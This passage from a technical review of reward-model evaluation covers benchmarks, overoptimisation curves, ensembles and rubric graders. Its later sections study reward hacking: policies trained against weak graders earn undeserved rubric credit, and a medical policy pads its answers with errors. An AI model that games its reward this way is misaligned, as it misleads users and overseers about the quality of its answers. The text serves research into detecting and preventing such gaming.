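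The labels for about half of the prompts come from language models, so the earlier concerns about circularity apply to factuality and safety. The overall score weights the six domains equally, so one prompt about precise instructions counts three times as much as one about focus. Someone choosing a reward model for medical answers should look at the factuality and safety scores separately.

### What the benchmarks report about trained models

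Frick and colleagues tested which scores predict the results of training. They trained copies of one language model with different reward models, put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected new votes. Ranking accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how much users liked a copy. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole chatbots correctly barely predicted this. Such measures average over many answers, but a policy learns from the scores of single answers.

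The copies were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on a fixed set of answer pairs. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *R-Align* that results from DPO tell us little about reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps writing new answers during training and can find ones that the reward model overrates.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning separately and got very different results. For best-of-*n*, one 8-billion-parameter language model generated 16 answers to each question from seven public tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test result of the answers it selected. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive overall, and scores in the mathematics domain were especially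 predictive of results on mathematics and programming tests.

The 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Developers usually choose among good models, and over a narrow range of scores the same amount of scatter produces a much weaker correlation. The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence that the benchmark can identify bad reward models, but it doesn't show whether a two-point lead predicts better training results.

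Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all trained policies to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. They kept the best checkpoint for each reward model across several settings, which probably narrowed the gaps between policies because it discarded any later training that made a policy worse.

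Policies trained on some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve. These reward models had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model, starting from their own language model and data, instead of downloading the model itself.

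### Ten reward models taking turns as the reference

An earlier experiment removed most of these complications, because its ten reward models differed only in their share of flipped training labels. For each of its 90 pairs of reference and learned reward, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared ranking accuracy with the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

share = (J(π̂) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

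J is the average score under the reference, π₀ is the starting policy, π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward, and π\* is the policy trained on the reference. If π₀ scores 2, π̂ scores 5 and π\* scores 6, the share is 75%.

The study used Spearman's correlation to measure the link between accuracy and the share achieved. This correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy clearly helped predict the share achieved, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

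A simple model explains why accuracy should predict anything. Suppose that the learned reward equals the reference plus independent random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. The study plotted the consequences numerically, but for best-of-*n* they reduce to a short formula:

share = sin(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

Here π is the constant 3.14..., and accuracy is measured on random pairs of the policy's own answers. An accuracy of 60% gives a share of 31%, 75% gives 71%, and 90% gives 95%. The curve is steep for poor reward models and almost flat for good ones, so the last few points of accuracy add little even in this ideal case.

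Several of the 90 pairs were far from the expected curve. Some learned rewards kept improving the policy as optimisation increased, while others with about the same accuracy started to make it worse (see the next section). Systematic errors can cause such a decline, though independent noise can't, because a policy that searches for high scores will find those errors. Randomly flipped labels are a milder error than a bias towards long or flattering answers, so the correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may be higher than an evaluator should expect with ordinary reward models.

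The same study examined which test data make accuracy more predictive. With best-of-*n*, accuracy predicted results better when the test prompts were on the same subject. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy in other subjects. With PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15. The study suggests that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. Rewording the test prompts had little effect on the correlation for best-of-*n* but steadily weakened it for PPO.

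The quality of the compared answers mattered more than which language model had written them. The most informative comparisons were between middling and poor answers for best-of-*n*, and between very good and middling answers for PPO. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further, so the policy ends up writing answers near the top of the range, where the reward model has to tell good answers from very good ones.

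Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-*n* and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both increases are within the uncertainty of the two-answer figures. With a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five answers takes experts more comparisons than judging one pair. With a fixed number of comparisons and simulated annotators who sometimes err, extra answers helped somewhat for best-of-*n* and made no clear difference for PPO. An evaluator with 600 labels therefore has little reason to collect long rankings for a few questions if the policy will be trained with PPO.

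### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm and others make training faster, whereas the discussion above treats them all as defects. Whether an error is harmful, harmless or helpful depends on what the policy tends to write before training starts.

Their analysis covers policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. The policy gives each answer a weight and writes it with a probability proportional to the exponential of that weight. In the simplest case, where learning about one answer has no direct effect on the weights of the others, training changes each weight at the speed

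probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training quickly raises the probability of an answer that scores above average and that the policy already produces often. For example, a medical question might have three possible answers, with reward values taken from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations. The learned reward matches the reference except that it gives the mediocre answer the lowest score.

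| Answer | Starting probability | Reference reward | Speed with reference | Learned reward | Speed with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Bad | 45% | −1 | −0.45 | −1 | −0.045 |

The policy's average reward at the start is 0 under the reference and −0.9 under the learned reward. Under the reference, the mediocre answer gains weight eight times as fast as the best one because the policy writes it ten times as often. According to the equations, the mediocre answer eventually rises to about 95% of the policy's answers and the best one falls to about 2%. Training then nearly stalls because almost every answer the policy writes earns close to the average reward.

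With the learned reward, only the best answer scores above average, and its probability reaches about 90% by the same point in training. Training on the reference takes more than twenty times as long to reach that probability. Yet the learned reward is less accurate than the reference, at 67% rather than 100%, because it gives the mediocre and bad answers the same score and so ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

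Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Whether the error is useful depends on the starting policy. If the best answer began at 50% and the mediocre one at 5%, training on the reference would go straight to the best answer, and the error would make little difference. If the policy practically never wrote the best answer, a reward that penalized the mediocre one would leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

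According to the analysis, there are also errors that do little harm. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, unless the answer is in fact the best one. An answer scored below average normally gains no weight, however low its score is. Another is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes.

The guarantee for rare answers is weak, though, because the required rarity grows exponentially with the length of training. With the largest possible error and the time units of the example above, policies trained on the two rewards are guaranteed to stay within 1 percentage point of each other up to time 1 if the affected answers start with a probability below about one in two million. For the guarantee to hold up to time 2, that probability must be below about one in 50 billion, and the example ran to about time 13. This is a worst-case bound, but it does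 not justify ignoring rare answers in a long training run.

One familiar harmful error occurs when the reward model gives a bad answer the highest score and the policy learns to write it. Another, less obvious error occurs when the reward model gives a middling score to a bad answer that the policy often writes. The policy can then get stuck on that answer, as it did on the mediocre one in the example.

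The theory's main weakness is that it covers only one prompt, a very simple policy and exact updates. Real answers also resemble each other, so learning to avoid one can make a similar one less likely. Shang and colleagues show that this can reverse the result. If the mediocre answer is similar enough to the best one, training on the reference reaches the best answer without getting stuck, while penalizing the mediocre answer can keep the policy from ever reaching it. Language models often improve by refining mediocre answers, so it is hard to know in advance which case applies.

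Shang and colleagues found both the benefit and the risk in an experiment with a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to start its answer with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The model learned only the easier instruction when each one earned half a point. When only answers that followed both instructions earned anything, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Both rewards tended to work well when the instructions were similarly difficult at the start of training.

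### Leaving out errors that probably do no harm

Shang and colleagues used the theory to define a modified measure, harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as wrong only if the reward model gives the rejected answer a score at least as high as both the preferred answer's score and the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1, the rejected answer 2 and the policy's own answers 4 on average. This comparison is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would push the policy away from both answers.

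The study trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times, and used ArmoRM as the reference. It tested which kind of accuracy best predicted how much the reference score rose. The first two columns of figures use comparisons from the training prompts and the last uses RewardBench 2. The correlations are Spearman's, calculated from the published results for each reward model.

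| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the results of training better for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the others. Qwen3-1.7B was a base model without chat training, and its answers scored so low that very few errors counted as harmless. Weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to write the answers did not consistently help.

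With only 13 reward models, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The only stronger one in the table is the −0.9 for OLMo on RewardBench 2. For that policy, choosing a reward model by its benchmark accuracy would have been worse than choosing at random. The likely cause is that the benchmark's prompts and answers differ from those in training. Wrong labels can't be the cause, because Shang and colleagues relabelled the RewardBench 2 answers with ArmoRM, the reference they also used to score the policies.

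The result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found. They measured it for best-of-*n*, with far more reward models and on test questions that mostly have right answers. Their own PPO experiments had already shown that a reward model with a high score can give poor results in training.

How well a reward model works in training can depend heavily on the policy being trained. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model ranked 83% of the training comparisons correctly, a little better than most of the others. It gave the worst result of all 13 reward models for both Llama models and for Qwen, and a GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B's answers less than 1% of the time. For OLMo, the same reward model produced the largest rise in reference score.

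A developer mainly wants to pick a good reward model, and harm-aware accuracy was more useful for this than its correlations suggest. Choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have lost 26%, 18%, 16% and 3% of the best available gain for the four policies, in the order of the table. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost nothing for the two Llama models, 22% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Choosing by accuracy on RewardBench 2 would have lost 28%, 24%, 25% and 6%.

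Harm-aware accuracy can also be misleading. A reward model that scores all of the policy's current answers very highly would pass nearly every comparison, because the rejected answers would score below the average of those answers. It therefore makes sense to report harm-aware accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models are language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Lai and colleagues argue that these reasons reveal weaknesses that accuracy does not measure. In their example, a user is upset after a bad presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more bullet points instead of showing more sympathy.

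Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models that had similar ranking accuracy. RRM-32B agreed with human preferences on 74.7% of the comparisons in the HelpSteer3 dataset, and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the tests even as its learned reward rose. RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

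To measure whether a reward model reaches the right verdict for the right reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison. For HelpSteer3, Gemini summarised human annotators' comments, and for two other datasets it inferred the explanation from the label. It then checked whether the reward model's reasons included the decisive points. The fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the trained policies' average test results was 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for the fidelity score. The difference was similar on the other two datasets.

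These correlations apparently rest on only seven reward models, RRM-32B and six based on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, all used to train the same policy. Without RRM-32B, the published figures give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but most of the original gap between 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity comes from RRM-32B, which had average accuracy, poor reasons and a very bad training result. The gap is a useful warning about RRM-32B, but weak evidence that fidelity predicts training results in general.

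The reference explanations are another weak point, since there can be more than one good reason to prefer an answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these explanations and checked the models' reasons against them. It also had the highest fidelity score of all the models tested on two of the three datasets. People who repeated its checks on 53 cases mostly agreed with it (F1 score of 0.90), but they used the same reference explanations.

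The better evidence comes from training reward models on their reasons. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts for matching reasons. The first became slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, but its share of unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%, while the second version's share fell to 29%. The policy trained with the second version averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the first and 53.9 before training. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the second version's advantage was also about two points.

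### Ranking runs and policies in control tasks

For robots, thermostats and other control systems, an evaluator can rank whole runs (trajectories) instead of answers. Muslimani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of runs with the order of their returns under the learned reward. It uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

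coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose someone ranks four evenings of thermostat control in the order A, B, C, D, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This is ranking accuracy on a different scale, since an accuracy of 5/6 (83%) becomes 2 × 5/6 − 1.

The coefficient needs no reference scores, and potential shaping doesn't affect it if the runs start under the same conditions. If they start in different states, shaping can change their order. Gleave and colleagues found the same problem when they correlated the returns of whole runs. Muslimani and colleagues extend the method from single runs to distributions of runs, so that people can compare the typical behaviour of two policies. In their small study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners,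 access to the coefficient raised the success rate in picking rewards that trained good policies by 41%. The study tested how well people choose among rewards with the coefficient's help and didn't measure how closely the coefficient tracks regret.

Ranking policies has an advantage over ranking single runs, because a good policy can have an unlucky run. However, people have to watch many runs before they can rank policies reliably. PPAC, the measure that Wang and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, avoids this work by ranking the policies automatically, but it assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert.

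Assuming that the expert is optimal does no harm if every other policy in the comparison is worse, because the expert then belongs at the top anyway. If another policy is better, the assumption can penalize a learned reward for ranking the policies correctly. Suppose the expert keeps the room within two degrees of the target for 80 of 90 steps, and another policy does so for 88. A learned reward that correctly ranks the second policy higher would get a lower score, because the reference ranking puts the expert first. People often use reinforcement learning because they want a policy that outperforms their demonstrations. For that purpose, the evaluator needs at least some human comparisons between the expert's runs and the best runs of other policies.

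## Training against the learned reward and scoring with the reference

Ranking accuracy measures how a learned reward scores answers that already exist. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* warns that accuracy alone may miss overoptimisation, which appears only once a policy is optimised for high scores. The third way to compare two rewards is to train a policy on the learned reward, save copies of it during training, and score answers from each copy with the reference. The reference is not used in training.

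Plotting each reward against the amount of optimisation gives two curves. If both rise, the learned reward is still improving the policy. Overoptimisation begins at the peak of the reference curve, which is where training should have stopped.

### Measuring the amount of optimisation

Training steps are a poor unit for the horizontal axis, because one step can change a policy a lot or hardly at all. Most studies use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the trained policy π:

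KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The average is over answers y that the trained policy writes. Suppose the trained policy writes only the best eighth of the starting policy's answers, in the same proportions as before. Each of these answers is now eight times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1.

For best-of-*n* sampling, there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 samples this gives 1.8, and with 1,000 samples 5.9. The formula assumes that ties are rare. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound, since choosing from more samples changes little when the policy nearly always produces the same short answer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes using the starting policy's probability of producing the chosen answer to estimate the divergence.

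### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and scored the results with the gold model. Any gap between the smaller model's score and the gold score therefore comes from what the smaller model failed to learn.

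The gold score rose at first and then fell, both with best-of-*n* and with reinforcement learning. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-*n*: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient a sets how steeply the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it then bends down. For best-of-*n*, the score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples.

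| Samples | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping early. Going well past the peak also does little harm at first.

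For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = a/b − 1. The same coefficients would put it at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400. Each method has its own fitted coefficients, so this is not a forecast, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the policy and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

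Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. More data did too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing the policy for diverging from its starting point had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on their settings.

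### Why the curve can turn down

Independent random noise can't cause the fall, but it does make the learned reward promise too much. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, then for each point that the learned score rises, the gold score rises on average by

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The gold score falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

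*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which the true reward can improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover when a model is trained against an imperfect learned reward. The outcome depends on how the learned reward's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. An evaluator who has seen only a rising curve therefore knows little about what further training will do to the true reward.

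A recent study asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(KL, log M)

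where M is the number of comparisons. Once the KL divergence exceeds log M, further optimisation can't add to the gain and may reduce it. Because the KL divergence of best-of-*n* grows like log n, a developer who doubles the comparisons can afford to roughly double the number of samples, but the gain from doing so keeps shrinking.

Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold scores fitted this curve closely, and much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted equally well. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

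### Ensembles and fresh policies

Gao and colleagues' labels contained no mistakes, whereas human annotators often disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and flipped 25% of the labels in half of the tests. They also tested an ensemble of five reward models, differing only in their random seeds, in place of the single one. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

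With best-of-*n* and up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not fall with either the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It did fall with the plain average when the labels were noisy, since one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still pull the average up. All three methods did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced the fall in reference reward but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the improvement. The five reward models learned from the same data, so none of these methods can help when all five overrate the same answer.

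McKinney and colleagues found that an ensemble can also help new policies trained from scratch on a finished reward. One of their simulated tasks rewarded an agent for staying in one of two rooms. The first policies, trained alongside the reward model, rarely left that room, so the reward model saw few examples from the other room and sometimes mistakenly gave places there a very high reward. Some new policies trained on a single reward model earned almost nothing. Every new policy trained on the average of five reward models did at least as well as the first one, because averaging lowered the mistakenly high rewards.

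The ensemble made almost no difference to the first policies, so someone who evaluated only those policies would have seen no reason to use it. This problem is probably milder for language models, because a new training run usually starts from a capable model rather than from random behaviour.

### What a gold model can show about people

A gold model is good for comparing designs, such as a large reward model and a small one, because it can score millions of answers by the same standard. It is less reliable for finding the point at which people would start to dislike the answers. The table illustrates this with a riddle from Gao and colleagues' experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It lists the answers that one small reward model chose from growing numbers of samples.

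| Samples | Chosen answer | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge was the right answer. The small model scored the tornado far above it, and the gold model's scores exposed this mistake. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, and the averaged curves count the pothole's higher score as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

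A reference can also agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still give the wrong curve. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected preferences from paid annotators and used them both to train reward models and to score the resulting policies. People's preference for the policies rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences instead, the fall disappeared, although GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority vote about as often as another annotator did (65% and 66%). With GPT-4's preferences, best-of-*n* with 1,024 samples also scored much higher than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred the policy from reinforcement learning.

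Dubois and colleagues suspect that label consistency explains the difference. GPT-4 gave nearly the same verdict every time, so the reward model learned from cleaner labels than human annotators provide. When they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels, the fall returned. Noise isn't the only possible cause. Gao and colleagues saw a fall with perfectly consistent labels, though most of their reward models were far smaller than the gold model and had more trouble imitating it.

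There is good evidence that overoptimisation also occurs when the reference is not a neural gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used accuracy on legal questions as the reference. Between training steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score usually fell only at much larger divergences, so a small KL divergence does not rule out overoptimisation.

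When no answer key exists, the reference is now usually a stronger language model acting as a judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from GPT-4o-mini and graded them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On a medical benchmark, the score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On a science benchmark, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

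A fixed bias in Claude can't explain this, because a judge that is always 5 points too strict lowers its whole curve by 5 points without changing the shape. A bias that depends on the style of the answers could, for example if Claude dislikes formulaic answers more than people do and the policy becomes more formulaic. Yang and colleagues concede that the curves alone can't rule this out. But the criteria on which the judges disagreed and the increasingly uniform answers suggest that the policy really was taking shortcuts.

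The opposite failure is harder to notice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies whose gold score kept rising, even though people who read the answers found them bad. So while a falling reference score is a reason to stop training, a rising one is evidence of improvement only to the extent that the reference is reliable.

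### A panel of three judges

Using several judges from different companies reduces dependence on any single one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." During training, one language model, the grader, marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. A criterion counted as met only if all three models marked it as met.

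Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in each field with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To check the panel, they compared all the models' judgments with experts' labels on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

| Model | Medicine | Science |
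|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel (all three reject) | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's members agree with experts about as well as human graders agree with each other on similar benchmarks. But the strong grader does equally well, so this test gives no reason to trust the panel over the strong grader when they disagree, though the panel has the advantage that the policy never trained on its verdicts. The conclusions about the weak grader are therefore firmer than those about the strong one. Another limitation is that the experts labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained against a grader.

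### The exploitation rate

A policy's rising score under the grader mixes real improvement with credit it doesn't deserve. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the grader accepts at one checkpoint but had rejected at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

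If the grader starts to credit ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate conservative.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak medical grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

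The rate could have risen from 39% to 65% without the grader making more mistakes later in training. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the policy earns 90 new credits fairly and 60 by mistake, a rate of 40%. If the policy later stops improving and earns only 30 fairly, the same 60 mistakes give a rate of 67%. The panel's scores suggest that something like this contributed. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Either way, most of the policy's new credit by then was undeserved, and the weak grader's score didn't show this.

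Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases the grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 to grade 1,000 conversations. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, which doesn't match its table.) The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. These results support the panel's verdict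 using different questions, rubrics and a different judge, although each comes from a single training run.

Panels are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the policy has learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

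### The same judges without the rubric

With the strong grader, the learned score and the panel's score rose together, and HealthBench scores also improved, so the training had worked by the standards described so far. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three judges to compare the trained medical policy with the starting model, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

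In ratings made without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Training on such rubrics encourages a policy to include anything that might earn a point, even if it may be wrong.

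For example, suppose a rubric for a question about insulin has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine are each met by mentioning a particular fact, and the tenth is met by making no errors. A short, correct answer mentions five of the facts and scores 6 out of 10. A long answer mentions eight but gets the dose wrong, and it scores 8 out of 10. A flawless grader would give the same scores, so the dangerous answer ranks higher because of the rubric itself.

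A stronger panel wouldn't change this. The gap between the true reward and the panel's score has two parts:

true reward − panel's score = (true reward − perfectly applied rubric) + (perfectly applied rubric − panel's score)

Better judges reduce only the second part, the errors in applying the rubric. The first part depends on what the rubric asks, so it would stay the same even if the judges never made a mistake. The judges could notice the errors and the padding, because they did so once the question allowed it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, draws the same conclusion from these results. It also reports that how a rubric is written affects training, since rubrics written without a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9.

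Training with a stronger grader reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, the overall quality of medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. For science answers, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

We can't treat the 78.4% as the true verdict either, because the question without the rubric wasn't neutral. The judges had to count false claims, score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and rate conciseness as one of five qualities before giving an overall score. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalise what the training had encouraged. The result also varied with the questions. By majority vote, excluding ties, the judges preferred the starting model on 82% of the study's own medical questions but only 57%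 of the HealthBench ones. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so we don't know which version of the question better reflects what they would want.

An evaluator who scores policies with a rubric should therefore also have experts compare some of the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric. If the experts prefer the starting model's answers, the evaluator has to rewrite the rubric and score the policies again, because replacing the judges won't help.

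## How errors in the reference change the verdict

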